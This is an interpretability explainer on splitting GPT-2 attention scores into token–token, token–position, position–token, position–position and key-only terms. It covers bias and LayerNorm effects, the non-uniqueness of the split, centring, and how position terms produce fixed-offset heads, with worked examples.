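# Splitting attention scores into token and position terms

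## What is a QK circuit, and where does position enter it?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in a text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens and predicts the next token at each position. Its attention heads carry information from one position to another, and the QK circuit is the half of a head that determines which earlier positions the head draws on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, like QK circuits because each one reduces to a single matrix that they can read off the weights. But the vectors this matrix acts on usually carry information about both the token and its position.

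GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but remains a standard model for interpretability research because so much earlier work has used it. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, room for 1,024 positions, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the default configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation.

### From text to the residual stream

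Tokens are the pieces of text. In GPT-2 a common word is usually one token, with the space before it included, while rarer words come apart. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, give the example of "Libertarian", which reaches the model as "Liber" and "tarian". For each token in the vocabulary the model has a learned vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding. GPT-2 has a second table as well, with one learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions. The vector that enters the first layer at position i is the plain sum of the two:

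x_i = (embedding of the token at i) + (embedding of position i)

In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

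Before a head reads the residual stream, a step called LayerNorm rescales each vector. It subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so one can multiply it into the head's weights once and then ignore it, as Elhage and colleagues explain in an appendix. The division can't be absorbed this way because it scales the whole vector by a number that differs from position to position. In the first layer, that number depends jointly on the token embedding and the position embedding.

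### The score, the weight and what gets copied

Let i be the query position, the one that attends, and j a key position, one that it may attend to. The head multiplies the vector at i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector at j by another learned matrix W_K to get a key. In GPT-2 small both are 64 numbers long (768 shared among 12 heads). The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

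score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

Here x stands for the residual-stream vector after LayerNorm. The second form is the one that matters for interpretation, because queries and keys are only intermediate steps. Multiplying the two matrices together first gives the same scores without computing either, though running the model this way would be very slow. W_QK is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because each query and key has only 64 dimensions, so most directions in the residual stream have no effect on any one head's scores. W_QK also need not be symmetric, so the score that "tarian" gives "Liber" doesn't determine the score "Liber" would give "tarian".

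The expression is bilinear: with one of the two vectors held fixed, the score is linear in the other. If x_j is a sum of two vectors, its score is the sum of the scores that the two would get alone. (GPT-2 also adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations, since a model can imitate them with one extra dimension that always equals one.)

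The softmax turns scores into attention weights. The head divides each score by 8, the square root of the head dimension 64, raises e to the result, and divides by the total over all the positions in view. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the weights the same, so only the differences between scores from the same query position matter. Before the softmax, a causal mask removes every position after the query position i, so that the model can't read the next token, which it is trained to predict. The tenth token therefore divides its attention among the first ten positions, including its own.

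The weights settle where the head takes information from. What it takes is the business of two further matrices, W_V and W_O, whose product is W_OV:

output at i = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV x_j

This is the OV ("output–value") circuit, and the head adds its result to the residual stream at i. Elhage and colleagues show how separate the two circuits are with a mistake that small models make. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". What the OV circuit copies depends only on the word attended to, which is "keep" both times, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit relates "keep" to the attending word and the OV circuit relates "keep" to the next word, but no part of the head relates all three words together.

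### Why position has to come from somewhere

An attention head with no position embedding and no causal mask gives each word the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", assuming each word is one token. At "bites", the query and the three keys are the same in both sentences, so each word gets the same score and weight. The output is a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it is also the same. The same reasoning applies to "dog", whose output just moves from the first position to the third. The MLP acts on each position separately, so the second layer receives the same vectors in a different order, and the argument repeats for every later layer. This property is called permutation equivariance, which means that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

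*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states this as a theorem about any transformer without a position signal, but the proof assumes that every position can attend to every other. The conclusion fails with a causal mask, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) had already shown.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains how the causal mask lets a model without positional encodings distinguish the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the head at c attends to the set {a, b, c} in both cases, so its output is the same. At the first position, the head attends only to a in one case and only to b in the other. The second layer therefore receives different vectors for the two sequences, and from that layer on even the output at c can depend on the order. Irie and coworkers had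 trained language models without positional encodings as early as 2019, some of them 112 layers deep. The studies that Irie reviews disagree on whether leaving out positional encodings helps or hurts.

*Position Coupling* (2024), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic, states that a one-layer decoder without position encoding predicts the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens and end in the same one. Given "12+34=" and "13+24=" digit by digit, it has to begin both answers with the same digit, although the sums are 46 and 37.

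The same limit applies to every first-layer head in a deeper model. In "she saw the cat chase the dog", a first-layer head without position information gives both occurrences of "the" the same score from "dog", and therefore the same weight, although one immediately precedes "dog" and the other is three words further back. The mask limits which positions the head can attend to but doesn't rank them. A first-layer head that reliably attends to the previous token (a previous-token head) therefore needs a position signal beyond the tokens and the mask.

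The mask does add some positional information to the weights. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace it to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later query positions. If all scores are equal, the third token gives each visible position a weight of 1/3, and the hundredth gives each 1/100. The scores themselves don't change, which is one reason to distinguish "score" from "weight".

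### Ways to supply it

Designers have put the position signal in at different points along the path from embedding to score.

- Sinusoidal vectors, added to the token embeddings: *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, built them from sines and cosines of different frequencies.
- Learned vectors, added in the same place: GPT-2 does this. The 2017 paper tried it too and got nearly identical results.
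- Distance biases: the scheme called ALiBi adds nothing to the vectors and lowers each score by a penalty proportional to the distance between i and j.
- Rotary encoding: the model rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that position affects their dot product only through the offset between i and j.

Rotary encoding is now the dominant choice in open-source language models, according to Ruscio and colleagues. Like ALiBi, it does not modify the residual stream. When position vectors are added at the input, position becomes part of the residual stream, and W_Q, W_K and W_OV all act on it. A head can then copy information about one token's position to another token, where any later layer can use it. Elhage and colleagues took an intermediate approach in their own models, adding sinusoids only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K. Position therefore affected where a head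 attended but was never in the vectors that the OV circuit copied.

### The circuit over tokens alone

The QK circuit that Elhage and colleagues made familiar has no position in it. Write W_E for the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings. For a head in the first layer they study the product

W_E^T W_QK W_E

which is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for a pair of tokens is the score that the first would give the second, wherever in the text the two stood. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 the table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read through, so they searched for the largest ones. Combined with the matching table for the OV circuit, these gave readable rules of the "keep … in mind" sort, straight from the weights and without running the model on any text.

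*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* leaves position out of its equations because several methods of encoding it were in competition, and including them "would complicate our equations". An aside notes that with standard position embeddings, the one-layer mathematics comes down to multiplying W_QK by those embeddings as well, but the paper does not develop this further. The omission was reasonable for the paper's aim, but a table of token pairs cannot account for some of the heads it describes. Its one-layer models tended to have a few heads that were primarily positional, including one that attended to either the present token or the one before it. In the two-layer model it analyzes, the most important first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it,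 depended on that head.

Leaving position out also makes an observed attention pattern hard to interpret. Suppose a first-layer head at "tarian" puts most of its weight on "Liber". W_QK may give this pair of tokens a high score because they form a word. Or the head may favour whatever token comes just before, and would do the same if "Liber" were a comma. In ordinary text the pieces of a word are adjacent, so both explanations predict the same pattern, and more text of the same kind will not distinguish them. Kamoda and colleagues criticise earlier work on how models recombine split words for not separating the effect of the tokens from a bias towards nearby positions.

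In GPT-2, the vector at each position starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, both of which can be read from the weights. The attention score is bilinear in these vectors, so a first-layer score expands into token terms, position terms, and terms that mix the two. By comparing these terms, we can measure how much a head attends to a word because of what the word is and how much because of where it is, which attention patterns alone don't show.

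## How does one attention score split into token and position terms?

Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i, and p_i for the embedding of position i itself. A first-layer head in GPT-2 compares the sum e_i + p_i with the sum e_j + p_j. If we leave out biases and LayerNorm for the moment, the score multiplies out like any product of two sums:

(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

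From left to right, these are the token–token, token–position, position–token and position–position terms. The first word names the query side. The token–position term depends on the query's token and the key's position j, but not on which token is at j. The position–token term depends on the query's position i and the key's token, but not on where that token is. Since W_QK need not be symmetric, a head can have large token–position terms and no position–token terms, or the reverse.

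*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) lists the same four terms as word-to-word, word-to-position, position-to-word and position-to-position. *LatentLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, writes them out for the slightly more general case where queries and keys have different position vectors.

Each term has its own table, which one can compute from the weights without running the model. For one head of GPT-2 small the tables have these sizes:

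| Term | Rows × columns | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| token–token | 50,257 × 50,257 | about 2.5 billion |
| token–position | 50,257 × 1,024 | about 51 million |
| position–token | 1,024 × 50,257 | about 51 million |
| position–position | 1,024 × 1,024 | about 1 million |

The position–position table is small enough to plot as a single image, and the causal mask makes almost half of it irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues studied the token–token table.

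The four tables together have about 2.6 billion entries. Without the split, a single table would need a row and a column for each of the 51 million token-position combinations, or about 2.6 million billion entries. The split reduces the number of entries by a factor of about a million, and it is possible only because the embeddings add and the score is bilinear.

### Biases and the two key-only terms

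GPT-2 adds a learned vector b_Q to every query and another, b_K, to every key. Writing x_i for e_i + p_i, the score becomes

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i)^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms don't contain j. For a given query they add the same number, call it c, to the score of every key, and the softmax removes it:

exp(s_j + c) / sum over k of exp(s_k + c) = exp(c) exp(s_j) / (exp(c) × sum over k of exp(s_k)) = exp(s_j) / sum over k of exp(s_k)

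The key bias b_K has no effect on the attention weights, so we can delete it from the analysis. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and check it on trained models. When they replaced all the key biases in RoBERTa and BART, two families of language models, with random numbers between −5 and 5, no entry of the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001, a difference they attribute to rounding. Replacing the query biases in the same way changed entries in the smaller RoBERTa model by up to 100. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch with and without key biases, and the average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250, respectively.

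The query bias does matter, because its term b_Q^T W_K x_j depends on the key. It splits in two as well, since x_j is a sum:

b_Q^T W_K x_j = b_Q^T W_K e_j + b_Q^T W_K p_j

These two terms depend only on the key. The first raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount for every query, and the second does the same for a position. Adding them to the four terms above gives the six-term formula that Kamoda and colleagues use for GPT-2's first layer. They call the first four "comparison" terms and the key-only pair "self-assertion" terms.

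*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) gives an example of a key-only position term. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of which token is there. In layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2, the key computed from the first position's encoding points in nearly the same direction as the head's query bias, b_Q, while the keys from all other positions tend to point away from it. The dot product with b_Q is therefore high at the first position for every query.

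### Added scores, multiplied weights

The exponential in the softmax turns a sum of scores into a product. Before normalisation, the weight on key j is

exp(token–token) × exp(token–position) × exp(position–token) × exp(position–position) × exp(key-only token) × exp(key-only position)

where each score already includes the division by 8. Every factor is positive. A term that is zero contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing, while a strongly negative term contributes a factor near 0, which can suppress a key that all the other terms favour. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, who add a learned key-only score to image models, describe its exponential as a gate on each token. A gate of 0 is the same as deleting the key.

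Suppose a query at position 3 can attend to positions 1, 2 and 3. After the division by 8, the token–token scores are (1, 0, 1), the position–position scores are (0, 3, 0), and the other four terms are zero. The token–token scores are slightly higher at positions 1 and 3, while the position–position score is much higher at position 2, just before the query. The total scores are (1, 3, 1), and the softmax gives weights of about (0.11, 0.79, 0.11).

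Position scores alone would give weights of (0.05, 0.91, 0.05), and token scores alone would give (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). Multiplying the two sets of weights key by key and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the combined weights. Averaging the two sets would give (0.23, 0.53, 0.23), which is far from the correct result.

The product form also means that tokens and position have no fixed shares of a weight. In the example, the token scores lower the weight on position 2 from 0.91 to 0.79, a loss of 0.12. If the position scores were all equal, the same token scores would lower that weight from 0.33 to 0.16, a loss of 0.18. The token scores do have a fixed effect on the ratio between two weights. Position alone gives position 2 about 20 times the weight of position 1, and the token scores divide that ratio by 2.7, as they would for any position scores. So it is safer to compare terms by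 their score differences between keys than by how much weight each one seems to explain.

The multiplication may also affect what a head learns. In *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020) split each attention score between pixels into a pairwise part and a key-only part. When they trained a network with only the pairwise part, attention from a pixel fell mostly on the same kind of object, with an overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.26 for random attention. In a network with only the key-only part, attention fell on the boundaries between objects, with an overlap of 0.46, compared with 0.14 for random attention.

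When both parts shared one softmax, the overlaps dropped to 0.32 and 0.17. The proposed explanation is that in a product, the learning signal for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so when one part suppresses a key, the other part learns very little from it. Giving each part its own softmax and matrices raised the overlaps to 0.76 and 0.70. The same algebra applies to token and position terms, although these are image models with a different split. A term in a trained head may therefore differ from what the head would have learned from that kind of information alone.

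### What LayerNorm does to the terms

So far the head has read the plain sum of two embeddings, without the LayerNorm step that comes first in GPT-2. For a vector x with d = 768 entries, that step is

LN(x) = diag(γ) (I − (1/d) 1 1^T) x / σ(x) + β, where σ(x) = √(Var(x) + ε)

Here 1 stands for a vector of ones, so the matrix in brackets subtracts the mean. γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Merging everything except the division into the head's weights changes them as follows:

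W_Q becomes W_Q diag(γ) (I − (1/d) 1 1^T), and b_Q becomes W_Q β + b_Q

with the old W_Q and b_Q on the right-hand side, and the same for the keys. Kamoda and colleagues carry out this step in full. It has a side effect that is easy to miss: the shift β ends up in the query bias, so a model with no query biases of its own still has key-only terms if its LayerNorm has a shift.

With these new weights, and σ_i short for σ(e_i + p_i), the exact score is

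score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q^T W_K (e_j + p_j) / σ_j

up to an amount that is constant across keys. It still expands into six terms that add up exactly. But each of the four comparison terms now carries the factor 1/(σ_i σ_j), each key-only term carries 1/σ_j, and these divisors mix token and position:

Var(e_j + p_j) = Var(e_j) + Var(p_j) + 2 Cov(e_j, p_j)

Even if the covariance is zero, the divisor is the square root of a sum, which doesn't separate into a token factor and a position factor. Strictly speaking, the position–position term is an entry in a table of positions divided by a number that also depends on the two tokens. One can still compute the term from the weights alone, because there are only 51 million combinations of token and position, each with one divisor.

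The query's divisor σ_i is the same for all keys, so it scales all the comparison terms together and sets how much they count relative to the key-only terms. The key's divisor σ_j scales everything at one key, which can change how the keys rank. In the three-position example, suppose we replace the token at position 2 with one that has the same undivided scores but a divisor 20 percent larger. The total score there falls from 3 to 2.5 and the weight from 0.79 to 0.69, even though no position has changed. If the score were negative, a larger divisor would bring it closer to zero and raise the weight.

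In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) work out when this interference disappears. A head can read position independently of everything else only if the whole vector has constant length. That requires the token part and the position part to each have constant length and to be at right angles to each other.

In GPT-2, token and position embeddings are nearly orthogonal. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average size of the covariance between them was 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. Token embeddings vary more in length, and their variance tends to fall as the token becomes more frequent in text (rank correlation −0.63). Layer normalization therefore tends to divide by a larger number at rare tokens, which makes the position terms closer to zero at a rare token than at a common one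 in the same position.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Menary and colleagues trained transformers to do addition and estimated that 90 percent of the vector lengths lay within 20 percent of the typical length. When they changed the lengths by up to 10 percent, about 1 percent of the sharply focused attention patterns moved to a different token. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a much weaker coupling in one small model, where the interaction between token and position made up less than 0.002 percent of the variance in what a first-layer head copied. But that figure measures variance in the copied vectors rather than in the scores, and the softmax can magnify small differences in scores. A common shortcut is to treat the divisor as a constant, which restores the clean split into six terms but introduces an error that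 has to be measured for each model.

### The split is not unique

There is a second difficulty, which would remain without LayerNorm. Choose any vector v, add it to every token embedding and subtract it from every position embedding. Each input vector contains exactly one of each, so

(e_i + v) + (p_i − v) = e_i + p_i

and the first layer receives the same vectors as before. GPT-2 uses its token embeddings a second time at the output, where their dot products with the final vector score the candidates for the next token. Adding v there raises the score of every candidate by the same amount, and the softmax over the vocabulary removes it. The model's predictions don't change at all, but the four terms do.

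No other change to the embeddings keeps all the sums the same. The change in each token's embedding must cancel the change in every position's embedding, because any token can appear at any position, so all token embeddings must change by the same vector. We can therefore choose only one vector of 768 numbers freely.

Transformers have other redundancies of this kind, but not all of them affect the split. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts how many attention weights could change without affecting the model. One can multiply a head's queries by any invertible matrix and undo it in the keys, which leaves every score the same. In an attention layer of standard proportions, this freedom and its counterpart in the value and output matrices account for 1/(2H) of the weights, where H is the number of heads. For GPT-2 small, which has 12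 heads, that is about 4 percent. This freedom doesn't affect an analysis that uses only the product W_QK, because the product stays the same. The freedom to choose v can affect such an analysis, because it lies in the embeddings on either side of W_QK.

The three-position example shows how much the terms can change. Suppose position embeddings occupy two coordinates that the token embeddings don't use, and W_QK doesn't mix these two with the rest. Let

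p_1 = (0, 1), p_2 = (−1, 0), p_3 = (0, −1)

and let the position block of W_QK be 3 times a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. The rotation turns (a, b) into (−b, a), so the block sends the three positions to (−3, 0), (0, −3) and (3, 0). The dot products of these with p_3 are 0, 3 and 0, which are the position–position scores from before.

Now let v be (1, 0) in the position coordinates. The position embeddings become (−1, 1), (−2, 0) and (−1, −1), and the block sends them to (−3, −3), (0, −6) and (3, −3). The query position is now (−1, −1), so the position–position scores are 6, 6 and 0. Each token embedding gains (1, 0), and the dot products of (1, 0) with the same three vectors give token–position scores of −3, 0 and 3. The block sends v to (0, 3), whose dot product with the query position is −3, so the position–token score is −3 at every key.

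| Term | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| token–token | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| token–position | (0, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 3) |
| position–token | (0, 0, 0) | (−3, −3, −3) |
| position–position | (0, 3, 0) | (6, 6, 0) |
| total | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1) |

Both columns describe the same head. Before the shift, its position–position term is that of a plain previous-token head. After the shift, that term alone would divide attention evenly between positions 1 and 2, and the head seems to have gained mixed terms.

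The general formula narrows down what has moved. The new position–position term is

(p_i − v)^T W_QK (p_j − v) = p_i^T W_QK p_j − v^T W_QK p_j − p_i^T W_QK v + v^T W_QK v

The last two amounts are the same for every key, so the only change that can affect the weights is v^T W_QK p_j. This score depends on the key's position and not on the query. The token–position term gains it and the position–position term loses it. In the example, it is (−3, 0, 3). Similarly, v^T W_QK e_j moves between the position–token and token–token terms. The ambiguity is therefore whether to credit these key-only scores to the query's token or to its position.

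The shift adds the same amount at every key to the sum of the two terms that involve the key's position, so the softmax of that sum doesn't change. In the example, the sum is (0, 3, 0) before the shift and (3, 6, 3) after it, and both give the weights (0.05, 0.91, 0.05). These are the attention weights the head would give if every key position held the same token, which is the head's positional kernel for that query. With LayerNorm, the kernel must be defined for a particular token, since σ_j depends on which token fills the key positions. But it still describes how the head behaves, so the choice of v can't alter it.

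### Centring

The usual remedy is to fix v by a convention, and the most natural one is to subtract averages. Let ē be the average token embedding and p̄ the average position embedding, and put m = ē + p̄. Then every input vector is a sum of three parts:

x_i = m + (e_i − ē) + (p_i − p̄)

A shift by v raises ē by v and lowers p̄ by v. This leaves m and the two differences unchanged, so the three parts are the same whichever embeddings one starts from.

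Multiplying out the score now gives nine terms. Four are the old comparison terms with centred embeddings in place of the raw ones. Three have m on the key side and are therefore constant across keys. The remaining two have m on the query side:

m^T W_QK (e_j − ē) and m^T W_QK (p_j − p̄)

These are key-only terms, one for the key's token and one for its position. They have the same form as the terms from the query bias, so the two pairs can be merged by replacing b_Q with b_Q + W_Q m, the query that the average input vector would produce. After centring, the key-only terms describe how keys score against an average query, and the comparison terms describe how a particular query's scores differ from that.

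Kamoda and colleagues conclude that the scores of recent models such as Llama 3 can't be divided into comparison and self-assertion terms, because these models have no bias terms. This is true of terms that come from a bias, but a bias-free head with added position embeddings would still have key-only terms after centring, because its average query is generally not zero.

In the example, the average of the three positions is (−1/3, 0). For the query at position 3, the centred position–position scores are (−2, 2, 0) and the key-only position scores are (1, 0, −1). They add up to (−1, 2, −1), which is the original (0, 3, 0) with 1 subtracted from each score. Starting from the shifted embeddings gives the same numbers. The centred position–position term alone differs slightly from the clean previous-token pattern, because it scores the query's own position above position 1. Adding back the key-only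 term restores the pattern.

Yin and colleagues centre at a later point, subtracting the mean query μ_q and the mean key μ_k from the finished queries and keys:

q_i^T k_j = (q_i − μ_q)^T (k_j − μ_k) + μ_q^T k_j + q_i^T μ_k + μ_q^T μ_k

The last two terms are constant across keys, so they drop out, leaving a centred pairwise term and a key-only term. The key-only term μ_q^T k_j is the average score that key j receives from all queries. Herr and colleagues observed something similar in their image models, where the learned key-only score came to approximate the average score in each key's column, more closely in deeper layers.

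Centring the finished queries and keys avoids complications from LayerNorm, because its division has already happened. But the means then come from one particular input, here the pixels of one image, so they can't be read off the weights. Centring the embeddings gives fixed means, but LayerNorm's division then has to be accounted for. The three terms with m on the key side carry a factor 1/σ_j, so they are constant across keys only to the extent that σ_j is, and an exact calculation has to keep them.

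We must also choose how to weight the average over the vocabulary. Counting each of the 50,257 tokens once makes ē mostly an average of rare tokens, while weighting by frequency in text makes it mostly an average of common words and punctuation. Kamoda and colleagues counted every token once when they calculated a typical LayerNorm divisor for each position. Rare tokens tend to have larger variance, so that average is probably somewhat higher than the typical divisor in running text.

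The choice of weights determines what the position terms mean. If the centred token embeddings average to zero, so do the mixed terms, as *LatentLLM* notes for a related quantity. Ignoring LayerNorm's divisor, the centred position–position term plus the key-only position term is then the average score between two positions, up to a constant across keys. This average is taken over tokens drawn independently with the chosen weights, whereas neighbouring tokens in real text often belong to the same word or phrase. The mean-based decomposition instead averages hidden states over actual texts, and it also applies to deeper layers.

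Changing the vocabulary weights moves key-only scores into or out of the token–token and token–position terms. Apart from the divisor, it does not change the centred position–position term, which depends only on the average over positions. That average also requires choosing weights, because the causal mask makes some positions available as keys more often than others. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first position is a key for all 1,024 queries and the last for only one.

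## How can a position–position term make a head look a fixed distance back?

In a head's position–position table, row i holds the scores for query position i against each key position up to i. If a head looks a fixed distance back, its high scores lie along one diagonal. This diagonal is just below the main one if the head looks at the previous position, and one further down if it looks two positions back. A single matrix, W_QK, has to produce the diagonal for all 1,024 positions in GPT-2 small.

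### Reading the table

The three-position example from the previous section extends easily to a longer text. Its position embeddings turn by 90 degrees with each step, so they repeat every four positions. With the original block of W_QK (3 times a 90-degree rotation), the first six positions give this table:

| Query position | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
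| 1 | 0 | | | | | |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | | | | |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | | | |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | | |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Averaging along each diagonal gives the score as a function of distance: 0 for the query's own position, then 3, 0, −3, 0 and 3 for distances 1 to 5. The largest entry in each row shows where the head would attend most if the position–position term were the only one. In rows 2 to 5, that is the previous position. In row 6, positions 5 and 1 tie because they have the same embedding.

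Adding the same amount to every entry in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so it helps to subtract each row's own-position entry before averaging along the diagonals. Otherwise, a drift in these amounts from row to row shows up in the profile even though it doesn't affect attention, because the diagonals for long distances contain only late rows. If the aim is to find the positional kernel, the table should also include the key-only position term.

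In the example, every diagonal is constant, so the score depends only on distance. A table like this is called a Toeplitz matrix. Trained models only come close to this, and two papers measure how close. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2021) finds the Toeplitz matrix that best fits a table and reports the share of the table's variance that it explains, which is 1 for a perfect fit. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) computes an "offset variance", which is the squared difference between each entry and its diagonal's average, averaged over all entries that the mask allows.

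Offset variance can be misleading in both directions. For a proof, Huang and colleagues construct a head that looks one position back in the first three quarters of the context and two positions back after that, with a score of 2 at the target and 0 elsewhere. This head doesn't look a fixed distance back, but its offset variance is only about 0.003 by their formula, because just two of the 1,024 diagonals are uneven. You could see the switch from the largest entry in each row.

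Suppose every score rises by 0.057 with each step in the key's position. For any one query, this is the same as a small penalty on distance, so the attention weights depend only on distance. The table's offset variance is still about 142, because the scores rise steadily along each diagonal.

### A shift in position is a rotation

The sinusoidal embedding of position n contains a pair of numbers, (cos ωn, sin ωn), for each of several frequencies ω. Each pair is a point on a circle, and moving m positions along the text rotates it by the angle ωm from any starting position. *CAPE* (2021) writes this for the whole vector as E(n + m) = S^m E(n), where the matrix S is the same for every n.

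Elhage and colleagues use this property in a footnote to explain how a one-layer model can have a head that attends to a relative position. Write R(θ) for an anticlockwise rotation by θ, and let the part of W_QK that acts on one pair be A × R(ωk), where A is a positive weight. Then

p_i^T A R(ωk) p_j = A p_i^T p_(j+k) = A cos(ω(i − j − k))

The matrix moves the key's embedding k positions forward before comparing it with the query's. The two match when the key is k positions back, so the score peaks at j = i − k. The same matrix works for every query position because the score depends only on i − j. In the six-position table, ω is 90 degrees, k is 1 and A is 3.

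With k = 0, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and the score is a plain dot product. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that the dot product of two sinusoidal embeddings depends only on the distance between them. It peaks at distance zero and has the same value three positions back as three positions ahead. The rotation moves the peak to a chosen side.

One wave on its own repeats. In the table the score returns to 3 at distances 5, 9, 13 and so on, so the hundredth position would divide most of its attention among 25 keys and give the previous one less than 4 percent. A head can avoid this by using several frequencies, each rotated by its own angle for the same offset k:

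score(i, j) = sum over frequencies f of A_f cos(ω_f (i − j − k))

At distance k every cosine equals 1. At other distances the cosines are out of phase and partly cancel, so their sum has one main peak.

Some heads use the repetition. In a small transformer that Huang and colleagues trained on a task with interleaved sequences, one head's position–position scores are about 2 at even distances and −1.5 at odd ones. These scores form a wave of period 2 with a weight of 1.75, plus a constant. This pattern lets the head attend to every second position, which the task requires.

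The rotation argument could also explain Elhage and colleagues' one-layer head that attends to either the present token or the previous one, because k need not be a whole number. With k = 1/2, the present and previous positions get equal scores, and the token terms can determine which gets more attention. This is only one possible explanation. The footnote shows that W_QK could contain a suitable rotation, but doesn't identify one in that head's weights.

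### Pairing each position with its predecessor

A head can also look one position back when its position embeddings have no wave structure at all. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat weight matrices as memories that store pairs of vectors. For a previous-token head, the matrix is

W_QK = sum over t from 2 to T of p_t p_(t−1)^T

Each term is an outer product, a matrix built from one column vector and one row vector. For a query at position i and a key at position j, it contributes (p_i · p_t)(p_(t−1) · p_j). If the position embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this is 1 when t = i and j = i − 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding the terms for all t therefore gives a table with ones just below the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Storing different pairs of position embeddings makes the head look a different distance back.

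In practice the embeddings only need to be nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in many dimensions are. With the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues use in most experiments, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically around 0.09. These small overlaps add noise to the table. They can't all be zero, because the model has more positions (256) than dimensions, as does GPT-2 small.

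Bietti and colleagues tested the construction on a simplified two-layer transformer. They froze the embeddings at random values, left out LayerNorm and gave each layer one head with a full-rank matrix. The training sequences resembled character-level text, except that within each sequence the same output character always followed a given trigger character. To predict that output, the model had to form an induction head, which requires a previous-token head in the first layer.

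To see what the first layer had stored, they checked, for each key position, whether the next position was the query position with the highest score. The matrix did learn these pairs, but much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Their explanation is that the head only has to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which is usually early in the sequence, so most of the training signal comes from early positions. With random embeddings, learning the predecessor of position 50 does little to help with position 200, whereas a rotation would cover both.

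The two constructions are less different than they look. If we put sinusoidal embeddings of a single frequency into the sum of outer products, then p_(t−1)^T = p_t^T R(ω), and over whole cycles

sum of p_t p_(t−1)^T = (sum of p_t p_t^T) R(ω) = (T/2) R(ω)

This is the rotation for k = 1 with a weight of T/2. Storing every pair separately therefore gives the rotation matrix when the embeddings are waves. Waves also require much less rank. A rotation for one frequency has rank 2, whereas each added pair of unrelated vectors raises the rank until the matrix reaches full rank. The heads of GPT-2 small have a rank of at most 64, a limit that Bietti and colleagues leave out of their simplified model.

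### How sharp the peak can be

The right position may have the highest score and still get little attention. If, after the division by 8 used in the worked example, the target's score is 3 higher than those of its two neighbours and all other keys score far lower, its weight is 1/(1 + 2e^(−3)), or about 0.91.

For a wave of weight A that turns through an angle ω per step, the margin over the neighbours is A(1 − cos ω). With period 4, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 in one step, so a margin of 3 requires a weight of 3. With period 1,024, one step is only 0.0061 radians. Near its peak, a cosine falls by about half the square of the angle, here 0.0000188, so the same margin requires a weight of about 160,000.

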